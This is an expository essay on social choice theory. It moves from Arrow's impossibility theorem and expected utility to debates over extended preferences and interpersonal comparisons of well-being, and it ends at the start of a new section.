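# Aggregating preferences over possible lives, uncertain prospects and long futures

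## Preferences, utilities and Arrow's theorem

Preference aggregation combines many people's preferences into one ranking for the whole group. Voters do it when they choose among candidates, economists do it when they rank tax policies by how well each suits the people who would live under them, and some philosophers do it to work out which of two lives is better to lead. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow started from the two methods that capitalist democracies already use, voting and the market, and then asked which methods of any kind would meet a handful of modest demands. One demand is that no single person decides the outcome, and Arrow proved that with three or more options, only rules that break this demand can meet all the others. His result set the agenda for modern social choice theory, the formal study of collective decisions.

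Arrow's options form a plain list, such as candidates, budgets or distributions of income. People also have preferences about more complex options. They may prefer one person's life to another's, a safe prospect to a risky one, or a small benefit now to a larger one in ten years. Theorists have proved impossibility theorems for each of these cases, but Arrow's is the one to understand first because the others use its vocabulary and often its method of proof.

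### Orderings, profiles and the majority cycle

Let $n$ people have preferences over a set $X$ of alternatives. We write $xR_iy$ when person $i$ likes $x$ at least as much as $y$, and $xP_iy$ when $i$ strictly prefers $x$, meaning that $xR_iy$ holds and $yR_ix$ does not. An ordering is a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties. Formally, $R_i$ is an ordering if it is reflexive (everything is at least as good as itself), transitive (if $xR_iy$ and $yR_iz$, then $xR_iz$) and complete (for any $x$ and $y$, $xR_iy$ or $yR_ix$ or both).

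A profile is a list $(R_1, \ldots, R_n)$ that gives one preference relation for each person. An aggregation rule $f$ turns every admissible profile into one overall ranking $R$, whose strict part is $P$. "Society prefers $x$ to $y$" is shorthand for $xPy$ and doesn't imply that a society has a mind. The rule has to cover profiles people might have, not just their actual one, because designers choose a voting system before anyone votes. Even small cases have many profiles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) notes that three alternatives have 13 possible orderings, so three people can form 2,197 profiles.

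Majority voting on each pair looks like an obvious rule. The Marquis de Condorcet found in 1785 that it can fail to produce a ranking at all. Suppose three people rank three alternatives from best to worst as follows:

- Person 1: $x, y, z$
- Person 2: $y, z, x$
- Person 3: $z, x, y$

Persons 1 and 3 prefer $x$ to $y$, and persons 1 and 2 prefer $y$ to $z$. If society's preference is to be transitive, it must then rank $x$ above $z$, but persons 2 and 3 both prefer $z$ to $x$. The majority preference is therefore cyclic, and whichever alternative the group picks, two of its three members prefer the same other alternative. Whoever sets the agenda can exploit this by choosing the order of votes. If the group first votes between $x$ and $y$ and then between the winner and $z$, the final choice is $z$. Starting with $y$ against $z$ leads to $x$, and starting with $x$ against $z$ leads to $y$.

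### Arrow's theorem

One might blame majority voting and look for something better. Arrow's approach was to write down what a better rule would have to be like. In the form that has since become standard, his conditions are these:

- Unrestricted domain: $f$ gives a result for every possible list of $n$ orderings of $X$.
- Social ordering: the result $R$ is always an ordering, never a cycle.
- Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one alternative to another, so does society. In symbols, if $xP_iy$ for every $i$, then $xPy$.
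- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall ranking of two alternatives depends only on how people rank those two. In symbols, if $R_i$ and $R'_i$ agree on $\{x,y\}$ for every $i$, then $f(R_1, \ldots, R_n)$ and $f(R'_1, \ldots, R'_n)$ agree on $\{x,y\}$.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person $d$ such that, in every profile and for all $x$ and $y$, $xP_dy$ implies $xPy$.

Arrow's theorem: for a finite number of people and at least three alternatives, no aggregation rule satisfies all five.

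The Pareto principle here applies only when everyone strictly prefers one option to another. Arrow did not need the separate condition of "Pareto indifference", which requires society to be indifferent whenever everyone is. A dictator in Arrow's sense is someone whose strict preferences society always shares. He need not give orders or even know that he is a dictator, and other people's preferences may still settle the matter where he is indifferent.

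The Borda count is a voting rule that violates independence. With four alternatives, each voter gives four points to her favourite, three to the next, then two, then one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one voter ranks $x, y, z, w$ and two voters rank $y, x, z, w$, so $y$ beats $x$ by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves $y$ from second place to last, $y$ drops to 9 points and $x$ wins, even though no voter has changed her ranking of $x$ relative to $y$. The example also provides one of the better arguments for independence, because a voter who sincerely ranks $y$ second can get $x$ elected by pretending to rank $y$ last. Majority voting on pairs satisfies independence, since the result between $x$ and $y$ depends only on how voters rank those two.

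### Why the conditions clash

The proof uses the idea of a decisive group. A group is decisive for $x$ over $y$ if society prefers $x$ to $y$ whenever every member does. By the Pareto principle, the group of all $n$ people is decisive for every pair. The textbook chapter *Arrow's impossibility result* presents a two-step argument close to Arrow's own. The first step shows that a group decisive for one pair is decisive for all pairs, and the second shows that any such group with two or more members contains a smaller one.

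For the spreading step, suppose a group $V$ gets its way on $x$ over $y$ even when everyone outside $V$ has the opposite preference. Let the members of $V$ rank $x$ above $y$ above $z$, and let everyone else rank $y$ above both $x$ and $z$, with $x$ and $z$ in either order. Society prefers $x$ to $y$ because $V$ gets its way on that pair, and it prefers $y$ to $z$ because everybody does. By transitivity, it prefers $x$ to $z$. By independence, this last preference depends only on how individuals rank $x$ and $z$, and we required only the members of $V$ to rank them in a particular way. So $V$ is decisive for $x$ over $z$. Repeating the argument with similar profiles shows that $V$ is decisive for $z$ over $y$ and, after a few more steps, for every pair.

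For the shrinking step, we split a decisive group into two parts, $V_1$ and $V_2$, and use Condorcet's profile. Members of $V_1$ rank $x, y, z$; members of $V_2$ rank $z, x, y$; everyone else ranks $y, z, x$. Both parts prefer $x$ to $y$, so society does too. If society prefers $z$ to $y$, then $V_2$ has prevailed against everyone else, since only its members rank $z$ above $y$. If not, then society ranks $y$ at least as high as $z$, so it prefers $x$ to $z$, and $V_1$ has prevailed against everyone else. Either way, one of the two parts has won on some pair with all others opposed, so by the spreading step it is decisive on every pair. Because the population is finite, repeating the split eventually leaves a decisive group with one member, who is the dictator.

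Majority voting avoids dictatorship only by violating transitivity. Among three people, any two form a decisive group but neither is decisive alone, so the majority preference is not transitive on Condorcet's profile.

For three people and three alternatives, one can check whether some rule nobody has thought of does better. If all rankings are strict, there are 216 profiles and more than $10^{168}$ ways to assign a social ranking to every profile. *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni 2024) showed that the Pareto principle, independence and the avoidance of a few immediate cycles leave eight candidates. Three are dictatorships. One is majority voting, and one is "minority rule", which sides with the smaller camp unless everyone agrees; both cycle on Condorcet's profile. The remaining three reverse the opinion of one chosen person unless the group is unanimous. Suppose that person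 is person 1, and the rankings are $z, y, x$ for person 1, $y, z, x$ for person 2 and $z, x, y$ for person 3. Society then puts $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$ by reversing person 1, but $z$ above $x$ because all three do, so these rules also produce a cycle.

Arrow's theorem assumes a finite number of people, and a new proof for strict preferences in Bonifacio (2026), *Dictatorial profiles*, shows which part of the conclusion needs that assumption. With finitely many alternatives, unanimity and independence imply that, at every profile, the overall ranking matches somebody's ranking and no one who ranks the alternatives differently can change it alone. This holds for a population of any size, including an infinite one. The number of people must be finite only for the further conclusion that the overall ranking matches the same person's ranking at every profile.

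Escaping the theorem means giving up one of its conditions. Unrestricted domain is the easiest to give up where voters' actual preferences allow it. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting never cycles if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the alternatives lie along a line, such as from colder to hotter, and each voter likes them less the further they lie on either side of her favourite. Weakening transitivity helps much less. Allan Gibbard proved that if only strict social preference has to be transitive, the remaining rules give power to an oligarchy, a group that society follows when its members all agree and in which any member can block a strict preference that goes against her own. Giving up independence allows the Borda count and similar rules, but also some strategic voting. That seems tolerable in many settings, and the Stanford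 Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks on how little anyone has said, over many decades, to justify independence.

### Lotteries and expected utility

The Borda count uses the number of alternatives that someone ranks between $x$ and $y$ as a crude measure of how much she cares about the difference. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed a much better measure, based on the risks that a person is willing to take.

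A lottery is a list of probabilities, one for each alternative, that add up to one. A person has expected-utility preferences if there is a function $u$ from alternatives to numbers such that she ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of $u$. In symbols, she likes lottery $p$ at least as much as lottery $q$ exactly when $\sum_x p(x)u(x) \geq \sum_x q(x)u(x)$. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a function exists if and only if her preferences obey four axioms:

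- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if she likes $p$ at least as much as $q$, and $q$ at least as much as $r$, then she likes $p$ at least as much as $r$.
- Continuity: if she prefers $p$ to $q$ and $q$ to $r$, then at some odds she is indifferent between having $q$ and taking a gamble between $p$ and $r$. Nothing is so good or so bad that no odds could balance it.
- Independence: if she prefers $p$ to $q$, then she also prefers a coin toss between $p$ and $r$ to a coin toss between $q$ and $r$, whatever $r$ is, and likewise for a biased coin. The part that the two gambles share makes no difference.

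The last axiom is unrelated to Arrow's condition of nearly the same name. Critics attack it more often than the other axioms, since many people violate it in experiments.

We can find a person's utilities by offering her bets. Suppose that Ann ranks $x$ above $y$ above $z$. We set $u(x)=1$ and $u(z)=0$, and find the probability $t$ at which she is indifferent between $y$ for certain and a lottery that gives $x$ with probability $t$ and $z$ otherwise. If $t$ is 0.6, then $u(y)=0.6$, and she will take $y$ over an even chance of $x$ or $z$, because that gamble has an expected utility of only 0.5. If Bob has the same ranking but a $t$ of 0.2, he will take the gamble. Utility functions therefore distinguish Ann from Bob even though they order the three alternatives the same way.

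The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary, however. Let $v$ be any other function whose averages match Ann's ranking of lotteries. Since she is indifferent between $y$ and the lottery with $t=u(y)$, the averages must agree:

$$v(y) = u(y)\,v(x) + (1-u(y))\,v(z) = v(z) + \big(v(x)-v(z)\big)\,u(y).$$

Once someone has picked numbers for $x$ and $z$, the other utilities are fixed. So $v = au + b$ with $a$ positive, which is how Fahrenheit relates to Celsius. Only the zero and the unit can change. Utilities of 15, 11 and 5 describe Ann as well as 1, 0.6 and 0 do. Squaring her utilities keeps $x$ above $y$ above $z$, but it lowers $y$ to 0.36, below the 0.5 of an even gamble between $x$ and $z$, although she prefers $y$ to that gamble.

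This freedom to choose each person's zero and unit is why utility functions do not by themselves defeat Arrow's theorem. Suppose that Cara's utilities are 0 for $x$, 1 for $y$ and 0.5 for $z$, and add hers to Ann's. Alternative $y$ beats $x$ by 1.6 to 1. Multiplying Ann's numbers by ten changes nothing about Ann, but $x$ then wins by 10 to 7. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that this problem is general, and *Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) restates his result. Suppose that a rule must give the same answer however one picks each person's zero and unit, and that its comparison of $x$ and $y$ may use only the utilities of $x$ and $y$. A change of zero and unit can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order, so the rule can use only which of the two each person prefers, if either, which is the information Arrow started with. One could set everyone's worst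 alternative at 0 and best at 1, but then the comparison of $x$ with $y$ would depend on what people think of other alternatives, which violates independence.

More information about each person separately is therefore not enough. We also need some link between one person's scale and another's, or some limit on how far people can disagree. There are three natural ways to look for such a link or limit, and each enriches the things that people rank.

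One can let people rank options that specify who they are, such as being Ann as a teacher or being Bob as a banker. Such rankings compare different people's situations directly, and Roberts (2006) writes in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that theorists have long seen interpersonal comparison as "an escape route" from Arrow's theorem. One can also let people rank uncertain prospects, and apply the Pareto principle to lotteries or to acts whose odds people judge for themselves, in the hope that unanimous preferences between risks will settle how to weigh one person's gains against another's losses. Or one can let people rank whole streams of consequences over time, in the hope that their preferences share enough structure, such as a steady discount on later benefits, to rule out the preference profiles that produce cycles.

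## Preferences about being someone else

Many economists, and some philosophers, hold that a person's life goes better the more she gets what she prefers. Few defend this preference-satisfaction theory of well-being in its crudest form. People can want a stranger to recover from an illness without their own lives going any better when he does. They can also want things by mistake, like Ahmed in Greaves and Lederman's *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (2016), who prefers leaving home at six to half past because he wrongly thinks he would otherwise miss his train. Defenders of the theory therefore count only the self-interested preferences that a person would have if she were rational and fully informed. They also have to define "rational" thinly, as something like "having preferences free of cycles". If it meant "wanting what is good for you", the theory would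 depend on some other theory of what is good for you.

Comparing people is harder. Emily's preferences rank possible worlds by how good they are for Emily, and Faruk's rank them by how good they are for Faruk, but we can't tell from the two rankings which of them is better off. Expected utilities don't solve this problem, since each person's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit. Narens and Skyrms (2017), in *Accommodation dynamics for comparing utilities with others*, imagine that Adam offers to wash the dishes because he thinks he minds it less than Eve does. He is comparing differences in utility, so the zeros don't matter, but he couldn't work out her unit relative to his even if he knew every gamble she would take.

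Adam is making a unit comparison, which has the form "Eve gains more from one change than Adam loses from another". A level comparison has the form "world $x$ is better for Ann than world $y$ is for Bob". Anyone who thinks that people today are better off than the average slave in ancient Rome accepts a level comparison. Anyone who gives five dollars towards mosquito nets because a child would gain far more than the donor loses relies on a unit comparison. A government minister who wants to maximise total well-being has to compare units, and one who wants to help the worst off has to compare levels. If the preference-satisfaction theory allowed no facts of either kind, that would be a good reason to reject it.

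### Extended alternatives

In 1953 the economist John Harsanyi proposed that preferences could supply the missing comparisons if we also let people rank extended alternatives. An extended alternative is a pair $(x,i)$ of a possible world $x$ and a person $i$, which stands for being $i$ in $x$. An extended preference is a preference between two such pairs. We write $(x,i)R_k(y,j)$ when person $k$ likes being $i$ in $x$ at least as much as being $j$ in $y$, and $(x,i)P_k(y,j)$ when $k$ strictly prefers it. Person $k$ compares the lives of $i$ and $j$, and may be one of them or somebody else.

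Greaves and Lederman illustrate the idea with two people in a restaurant. Makena prefers meat to fish, and Laurence prefers fish to meat. Those are their ordinary preferences. But Makena can also compare being herself and eating meat with being Laurence and eating fish, where being Laurence includes having his taste for fish. Since each of them may eat either dish, there are four possible worlds and eight extended alternatives. If neither cares what the other eats, only four of these need separate places in a ranking. Suppose that Makena also ranks lotteries over the four, and that these utilities represent her preferences:

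| Extended alternative | Makena's utility |
|---|---|
| Being Makena and eating meat | 1 |
| Being Laurence and eating fish | 0.8 |
| Being Laurence and eating meat | 0.5 |
| Being Makena and eating fish | 0 |

Makena's ranking already contains level comparisons, since she would rather be Laurence with the dish he dislikes than herself with the dish she dislikes. It also contains unit comparisons, because getting the preferred dish adds 1 for Makena and only 0.3 for Laurence. She puts both people on one scale, so the choice of zero and unit no longer affects the comparison. If we multiply all four numbers by ten and add five, the gains become 10 and 3, and Laurence's is still three tenths of Makena's.

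The unit comparisons also require Bernoulli's hypothesis, the assumption that utilities derived from gambles measure amounts of well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark have disputed it. Somebody might be cautious about well-being itself, and prefer a life exactly halfway between a very good life and a poor one to an even chance of either. Her utilities would then understate the difference in well-being between the halfway life and the very good one. The level comparisons don't depend on this assumption, and most of the arguments below concern levels.

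### What it means to want to be someone else

Makena and Laurence are two people, and there is no possible world in which they are the same person. This looks like a serious problem for anyone who asks Makena to rank being Laurence against being herself.

Harsanyi told people to imagine being in someone else's position, with all of that person's attributes and tastes. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, objects that some of those attributes may be impossible for the person imagining them. In Adler's example, Sue Dean, a woman born in 1980, has to compare a life of Cleopatra's with a life of Shakespeare's. On many views of personal identity, nobody could have been born centuries earlier than they were, so Sue Dean could not have been the last Ptolemaic ruler or have written *Hamlet*. She might imagine only the attributes that she could have had, but the ones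 she leaves out could matter to how well the life goes.

Greaves and Lederman answer by distinguishing first-person beliefs from other beliefs, as philosophers of language had done for other reasons. John Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was making the mess. He could believe that somebody was making a mess without believing "I am making a mess". David Lewis described a madman, Heimson, who thinks that he is the philosopher David Hume. Heimson believes in the first person that he is Hume, without having to believe the absurdity that Heimson is Hume. If people can have first-person beliefs, they can have first-person preferences too, and Makena can prefer being Laurence without preferring that Makena be Laurence.

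Lewis's way of modelling such beliefs also works for extended preferences. A centred world is a pair $(x,i)$, where $x$ is a possible world and $i$ is a person in it. Believing "I am making a mess" means believing that one's own position is among the pairs $(x,i)$ in which $i$ is making a mess in $x$. An impersonal belief, such as the belief that Hume was born in Edinburgh, rules out whole worlds and never distinguishes between two people in the same world. The pair $(x,\text{Laurence})$ is an ordinary world with Laurence's place in it marked, so Makena can rank that place against her own even though no world makes "Makena is Laurence" true. Her ordinary preference for meat is the special case in which she is the centre of both pairs.

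Adler doubts that this helps. Sue Dean knows who she is, so she can treat "I am Cleopatra" only as make-believe, and people's preferences about fiction are a poor guide to well-being. She may prefer a quiet life as an accountant to a life of addiction that ends in a street fight just as she resolves to recover, but prefer the second as a story. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve suggests that she could take "I am Cleopatra" seriously if amnesia had made her forget who she was. But then she would lack the self-knowledge that a well-informed preference requires.

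Neither objection seems strong. Sue Dean could lead either of the lives in Adler's example herself, so the lesson is that people can judge any life as a story, including their own, and that we should ask them to judge lives in another way. The amnesia isn't necessary either. A sick woman who knows that she will stay sick can still prefer to be well, and her preference isn't about fiction. Likewise, Makena can know that she is Makena and still prefer to be Laurence.

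### Adler's sympathetic spectator

Adler's own solution replaces empathy with sympathy. To compare two lives that Cleopatra might have led, his spectator cares only about her, without imagining becoming her. He asks whether he prefers that she die of a snakebite after the battle of Actium or that the Romans imprison her for life. When a person directs this attitude at himself, we call it self-interest.

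The proposal also deals with preferences that have nothing to do with well-being. Adler imagines five people with incomes from $20,000 to $100,000 and a spectator who is impartial among them. She doesn't mind whether she is the richest or the poorest, since the distribution is the same either way, but the richest person is surely better off, other things equal. Someone who cares only about the person whose life she is ranking won't be indifferent.

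The spectator can't compare Cleopatra with Shakespeare this way, because nobody can care exclusively about two people at once. Adler instead asks the spectator to judge directly who is better off. Greaves and Lederman object that a judgement about well-being is a belief, whereas the plan was to derive well-being from preferences. Adler admits that his account involves evaluative judgements but denies that it is viciously circular. Similarly, the definition "an object is red if it looks red to normal observers" is informative even though it uses "red" twice. This may be a fair defence of a theory on which well-being depends on what people judge to be good for one another, but it doesn't defend the theory on which well-being depends on preferences alone.

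### Does everyone have the same extended preferences?

Makena's extended preferences may yield different comparisons between her and Laurence than Laurence's do. Harsanyi and Arrow thought that this conflict could not arise because, at bottom, everyone has the same extended preferences, a claim that Greaves and Lederman call the principle of full coincidence. In a passage that Broome (1993) quotes in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, Arrow suggested listing among a person's goods "not only the wine but the ability to enjoy and discriminate". If the list is complete, he thought, everyone should have the same utility function. We could then use the shared ranking to determine who is better off.

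Harsanyi's argument starts from the fact that preferences have causes, such as genes and upbringing, which shape what people want according to psychological laws. Suppose one person prefers a life of adventure, with a taste for adventure, to a quiet life with a taste for quiet, and another prefers the reverse. According to Harsanyi, they seem to disagree only because we have described the lives too briefly. Once the descriptions include the causes of each taste, they leave out nothing that could make the two people rank the lives differently.

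Broome thinks that this argument confuses the causes of a preference with its objects, and he has a simple example to show it. Let $c$ be the amount of comfort in someone's life and $e$ the amount of excitement, and suppose that her age $t$ affects how much she cares about each:

$$U(c,e;t)=\frac{t}{100}\log c+\left(1-\frac{t}{100}\right)\log e.$$

At 30 she prefers 40 units of comfort and 60 of excitement to the opposite mixture, and at 70 she prefers the opposite mixture. Now fix her life at 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement. With natural logarithms, her utility is 3.81 at age 30 and 3.97 at age 70, which may look like evidence that she would rather be old. But we can divide the function by $t/100$ without changing her preferences at any age:

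$$V(c,e;t)=\log c+\left(\frac{100}{t}-1\right)\log e.$$

The utility of the same life now drops from 12.70 at age 30 to 5.68 at age 70. Both functions represent her preferences between comfort and excitement at every age. Age comes after the semicolon because it is a cause of her preferences. She may also have preferences about getting older, but neither function represents them.

Harsanyi's universal utility function has the same form. It lists every cause of preference after the semicolon, and because the list is complete, the same function applies to everyone. But the function contains a different ranking of lives for each combination of causes. Listing the causes a second time, among the things ranked, doesn't reduce these rankings to one, because the people doing the ranking still have their own histories.

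Broome uses himself as a counterexample. He would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, because an academic has a slight chance of adding to knowledge. He realises that he wouldn't care about that as a financial adviser, but he cares about it now, when he is ranking the two lives. A financial adviser would presumably rank them the other way. Greaves and Lederman illustrate the same disagreement with Olga, who values intellectual achievement, and Neil, a banker who values high earnings.

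Broome takes Harsanyi and Arrow's second argument more seriously. If you or I took on all of Neil's characteristics, nothing would be left of our own personalities, so Neil's life would be exactly as good for either of us as it is for Neil. If people prefer one life to another exactly when it would be better for them, you and I must then have the same extended preferences. Broome accepts everything except the last step, because my preference can't be what makes Olga's life better for Olga than Neil's is for Neil. People might still tend to prefer what is better for them when they are rational and well informed, but then either the academic or the financial adviser must be irrational or misinformed. Broome finds that implausible, because lives contain different kinds of good and people can weigh them differently without making a mistake.

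Even if people did agree, we couldn't infer that they had discovered a fact. Narens and Skyrms define a trade-off constant as the difference between Eve's best and worst outcomes divided by the difference between Adam's, with both measured on one person's extended scale. Adam and Eve start with different constants, and each moves towards the other's whenever they argue about the dishes. In one of the paper's examples, Adam moves by one eighth of the gap each time and Eve by two eighths. Each argument therefore leaves five eighths of the previous gap, so the gap shrinks towards zero.

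Suppose that Adam starts at 0.5 and Eve at 1.4. They converge on 0.8, where Eve has less at stake than Adam. If Adam had instead given way by two eighths and Eve by one eighth, they would have converged on 1.1, where Eve has more at stake. The value they agree on depends on who was more stubborn. They may well come to believe that they have found the truth about each other, but Narens and Skyrms regard the result as a convention.

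Anyone who wants to base well-being on extended preferences has to combine rankings that differ, and Greaves and Lederman have shown that doing this faces a problem related to Arrow's theorem. Their other objection holds even if someone finds a good rule for combining the rankings.

### The principle of acceptance

Let $R$ now be the overall ranking of extended alternatives by well-being, and $P$ its strict part. Two conditions look hard to deny for anyone who thinks that well-being is the satisfaction of preferences:

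- Ordinary preference satisfaction: world $x$ is at least as good for a person as world $y$ exactly when she likes it at least as much for herself. In symbols, $(x,i)R(y,i)$ if and only if $(x,i)R_i(y,i)$.
- Strict unanimity: if everyone prefers one extended alternative to another, it is better. In symbols, if $(x,i)P_k(y,j)$ for every $k$, then $(x,i)P(y,j)$.

Greaves and Lederman prove that the two conditions conflict. Their proof uses an abstract pattern of preferences, but we can fill it in with Olga and Neil. Suppose that each of them has more talent for the career that the other one wants. In world $w$ they follow their hearts, so that Olga is an academic and Neil is a banker. In world $z$ they follow their talents, so that Olga is a banker and Neil is an academic. Olga cares most about being an academic and next about being good at her work. Neil cares most about being a banker and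 next about being good at his. Both apply these values to every life, whoever is living it, which gives the following extended preferences from best to worst:

- Olga: being Neil the academic, being Olga the academic, being Olga the banker, being Neil the banker.
- Neil: being Olga the banker, being Neil the banker, being Neil the academic, being Olga the academic.

Each ranking is consistent. Now we look for the overall ranking:

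1. Olga prefers academic life for herself, so by ordinary preference satisfaction $(w,\text{Olga})P(z,\text{Olga})$.
2. Olga and Neil would both rather be Olga the banker than Neil the banker, so by strict unanimity $(z,\text{Olga})P(w,\text{Neil})$.
3. Neil prefers banking for himself, so by ordinary preference satisfaction $(w,\text{Neil})P(z,\text{Neil})$.
4. Both would rather be Neil the academic than Olga the academic, so by strict unanimity $(z,\text{Neil})P(w,\text{Olga})$.

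The last step completes a cycle in which Olga the academic is better off than Olga the banker, who is better off than Neil the banker, who is better off than Neil the academic, who is better off than Olga the academic. Adding more people doesn't remove the cycle as long as they share the two unanimous preferences. The proof doesn't use Arrow's independence condition, and it requires only this one profile to be possible, rather than every profile.

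If we kept the first condition and dropped unanimity, comparisons between people would sometimes go against what every person prefers, which would be odd in a theory that derives well-being from preferences. It seems better to ask whether rational people could have the preferences in the example. Olga ranks being Neil the academic above being Neil the banker, although Neil wants to be a banker. Harsanyi's principle of acceptance forbids this, because it requires everyone's extended preferences about being Neil to follow Neil's own preferences about his life. In symbols, if $(x,i)R_i(y,i)$, then $(x,i)R_k(y,i)$ for every $k$. Under this principle, at least one of the two rankings above is impossible, so the cycle can't start.

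Harsanyi defended the principle as a form of consumer sovereignty, arguing that we must define a person's interests by her own preferences rather than by what somebody else thinks is good for her. That explains why the theory needs the principle, but it doesn't show that people's extended preferences obey it. Quinn can think that Petra should be free to order whatever she likes, and also think that if he were Petra, with all her tastes, he would rather have the fish she dislikes.

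To form an informed view about Petra's life, Quinn has to understand what it is like to be her, which he can do without adopting her values. Quinn and Petra can imagine exactly the same dinner, with the same tastes, and still rank it differently. The economist Prasanta Pattanaik, by contrast, argued that Quinn can't really consider being Petra without transforming himself into her in imagination.

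### Three ways out, and what they cost

For Greaves and Lederman, the defender of extended preferences has three options, none of them attractive.

A defender of the preference-satisfaction theory can keep a thin account of rationality, as most want to, and accept that the principle of acceptance is false. Olga may think so little of a banker's values that, if she had to hold them, she would rather lead an academic life that frustrated them than a banking life that satisfied them. She can still recognise that frustration is bad by preferring to be an academic with an academic's values rather than an academic with a banker's. These preferences are neither inconsistent nor ill-informed. But the cycle is then possible, and the obvious way to avoid it while respecting unanimity is to deny that Olga's and Neil's own preferences determine what is better for each of them.

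Adler is willing to deny that. Someone who cares about you wholeheartedly may still think you undervalue your health, so a sympathetic spectator may rank your possible lives differently than you do. This is a respectable view about well-being. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, objects that Adler has no independent theory of when to override people's preferences, and that if spectators never override them, sympathy yields the same rankings as empathy. The second point applies only when a spectator compares possible lives of the same person, because deferring to Olga about her life and to Neil about his doesn't settle how the two lives compare. The first point does apply, and anyone who supplies the missing theory is no longer explaining well-being by preferences alone.

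Alternatively, she can ask more of a fully informed person. Such a person would know everybody's preferences and how well-being depends on them, and so could work out who is better off than whom. It would then seem irrational for such a person to believe that one life is at least as good as another without liking it at least as much. So we may require that if $(x,i)R(y,j)$, then $(x,i)R_k(y,j)$ for every rational and fully informed $k$. The principle of acceptance now follows. If Neil likes banking at least as much as academic life for himself, then by ordinary preference satisfaction, banking is at least as good for him. By this requirement, Olga must then like being Neil the banker at least as much as being Neil the academic.

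The new requirement has a drastic side effect. If one life is at least as good as another, every rational and informed person must like it at least as much. So if two such people strictly disagree about a pair of lives, the lives are incomparable. The principle of acceptance limits disagreement about a single person's possible lives, but not about lives that belong to different people. In a country of any size somebody will disagree about almost every such pair, which makes almost all of them incomparable. If one person's informed preferences count education as bad, a life with more education is no longer better than another person's life that has less and is otherwise the same.

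Adler replies that widespread disagreement ought to produce incomparability. He tentatively favours the Pooling Rule, on which one life is at least as good as another exactly when every spectator ranks it at least as high. If facts about well-being are facts on which suitably informed people would converge, then there is no such fact when they would disagree. This is convincing for Olga and Neil, whose lives may well be incomparable, but much less so for the average Roman slave. A single well-informed eccentric who would rather have been the slave could prevent us from saying that anyone alive today is better off. Adler regards the amount of incomparability as an open problem and calls for research on other rules.

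The remaining option is to require full agreement. Rational and fully informed people would then rank lives exactly as the overall ranking does, so $(x,i)R_k(y,j)$ if and only if $(x,i)R(y,j)$. This implies full coincidence and the principle of acceptance, and lives no longer become incomparable because rational people disagree. But at least one of Olga and Neil must now be irrational. If neither of their lives is better and the two aren't equally good, both people are irrational, because each prefers one life to the other when neither is better.

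The drawback is that this gives a strange account of what Olga would prefer if she were rational. We can no longer find out by examining Olga and correcting her mistakes and inconsistencies. We have to know what everyone else would prefer under the same conditions, but their ideal preferences also depend on hers. Robert's ideal preferences could change because Sarah exists, even if he has no concern for her, since he counts as rational only if he agrees with a rational Sarah. The process may also replace people's deepest values, though the preference-satisfaction theory was appealing partly because people's own values determine how well their lives go.

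It is also circular to hold that one life is better than another because rational people prefer it, and that people are rational only if they prefer the better life. Greaves and Lederman compare this with saying that one plus one equals two because a rational agent believes it, and then defining a rational agent partly as one who believes the truths of mathematics.

A defender can reply that, as Greaves and Lederman concede, none of this is incoherent, and that some versions of the preference-satisfaction theory already allow ideal conditions to change a person's deepest values. She might also borrow Adler's comparison with colour. But we can identify normal observers by their eyesight without first settling which objects are red. On this proposal, we can't identify rational people until we have settled which lives are better.

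Greaves and Lederman conclude that defenders of the preference-satisfaction theory should look elsewhere, and they sketch two alternatives. One is to use the structure of each person's ordinary ranking, for example by treating two people as equally well off when each gets the option in the same position on their own list. Any two people would then be equally well off if each got their favourite world. The other is to treat strength of desire as a basic fact that we can compare between people, as we seem to do when we say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. Broome (1998) gives up on the theory instead. *Extended preferences* argues that if our knowledge of well-being could come only from preferences, we could not compare people at all, and since we obviously can, that knowledge must also come from something else.

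### People whose values change

All of these arguments assume that each person keeps the same preferences throughout life, but people's deepest values do change. Suppose that Olga values scholarship until she is forty and money afterwards, and that she remains a professor throughout. She gets what she wants only in the first part of her career. We could judge how good her life is as a whole by her preferences at one moment, but any choice of moment looks arbitrary, and Greaves and Lederman know of no appealing alternative within the ordinary theory.

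Comparing a person's utilities at different times again leads to confusing the causes of her preferences with their objects. Broome finds an example in a 1978 model of addiction by the economist Menahem Yaari, in which drinking whisky early in life increases the later desire for it. In Broome's simplified version, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the amounts of whisky that someone drinks at two times, and $b_2$ is the amount of bread she eats at the second. The utility functions $d_1d_2+b_2$ and $d_2+b_2/d_1$ fit her later preferences equally well.

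Suppose she later consumes 2 units of whisky and 6 of bread. Both functions give 8 if she drank 1 unit earlier, but if she drank 2, one gives 10 and the other gives 5. Yaari assumed that a sequence of consumption is better for a person if it raises her utility at some time and never lowers it. By that test, her earlier drinking seems to benefit her later self on one function and harm her on the other, although she may later have no preference about it. Yaari avoided the mistake in a later paper.

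Greaves and Lederman suggest treating all the moments at which a person has the same preferences as a separate individual, which they call a preference-slice. Olga at thirty and Olga at fifty are then two individuals, and if she recovers her love of scholarship at sixty, she rejoins the earlier slice. The ordinary theory cannot treat slices as individuals, because a young Olga whose preferences concerned only her own slice could have no preferences about the life of the woman she might become. With extended preferences she can have such preferences, because being the older Olga is one of the extended alternatives.

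If extended preferences let us compare people, they would also let us compare slices. We could then choose how to combine the slices into a lifetime total, perhaps by adding up their well-being, weighted by how long each lasts. But Olga at thirty and Olga at fifty may disagree about each other's lives as sharply as Olga and Neil do, and anyone who wants to compare them has the same three options. If disagreement makes Olga's life incomparable with Neil's, it can also make the first half of her life incomparable with the second.

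## Combining extended preferences that differ

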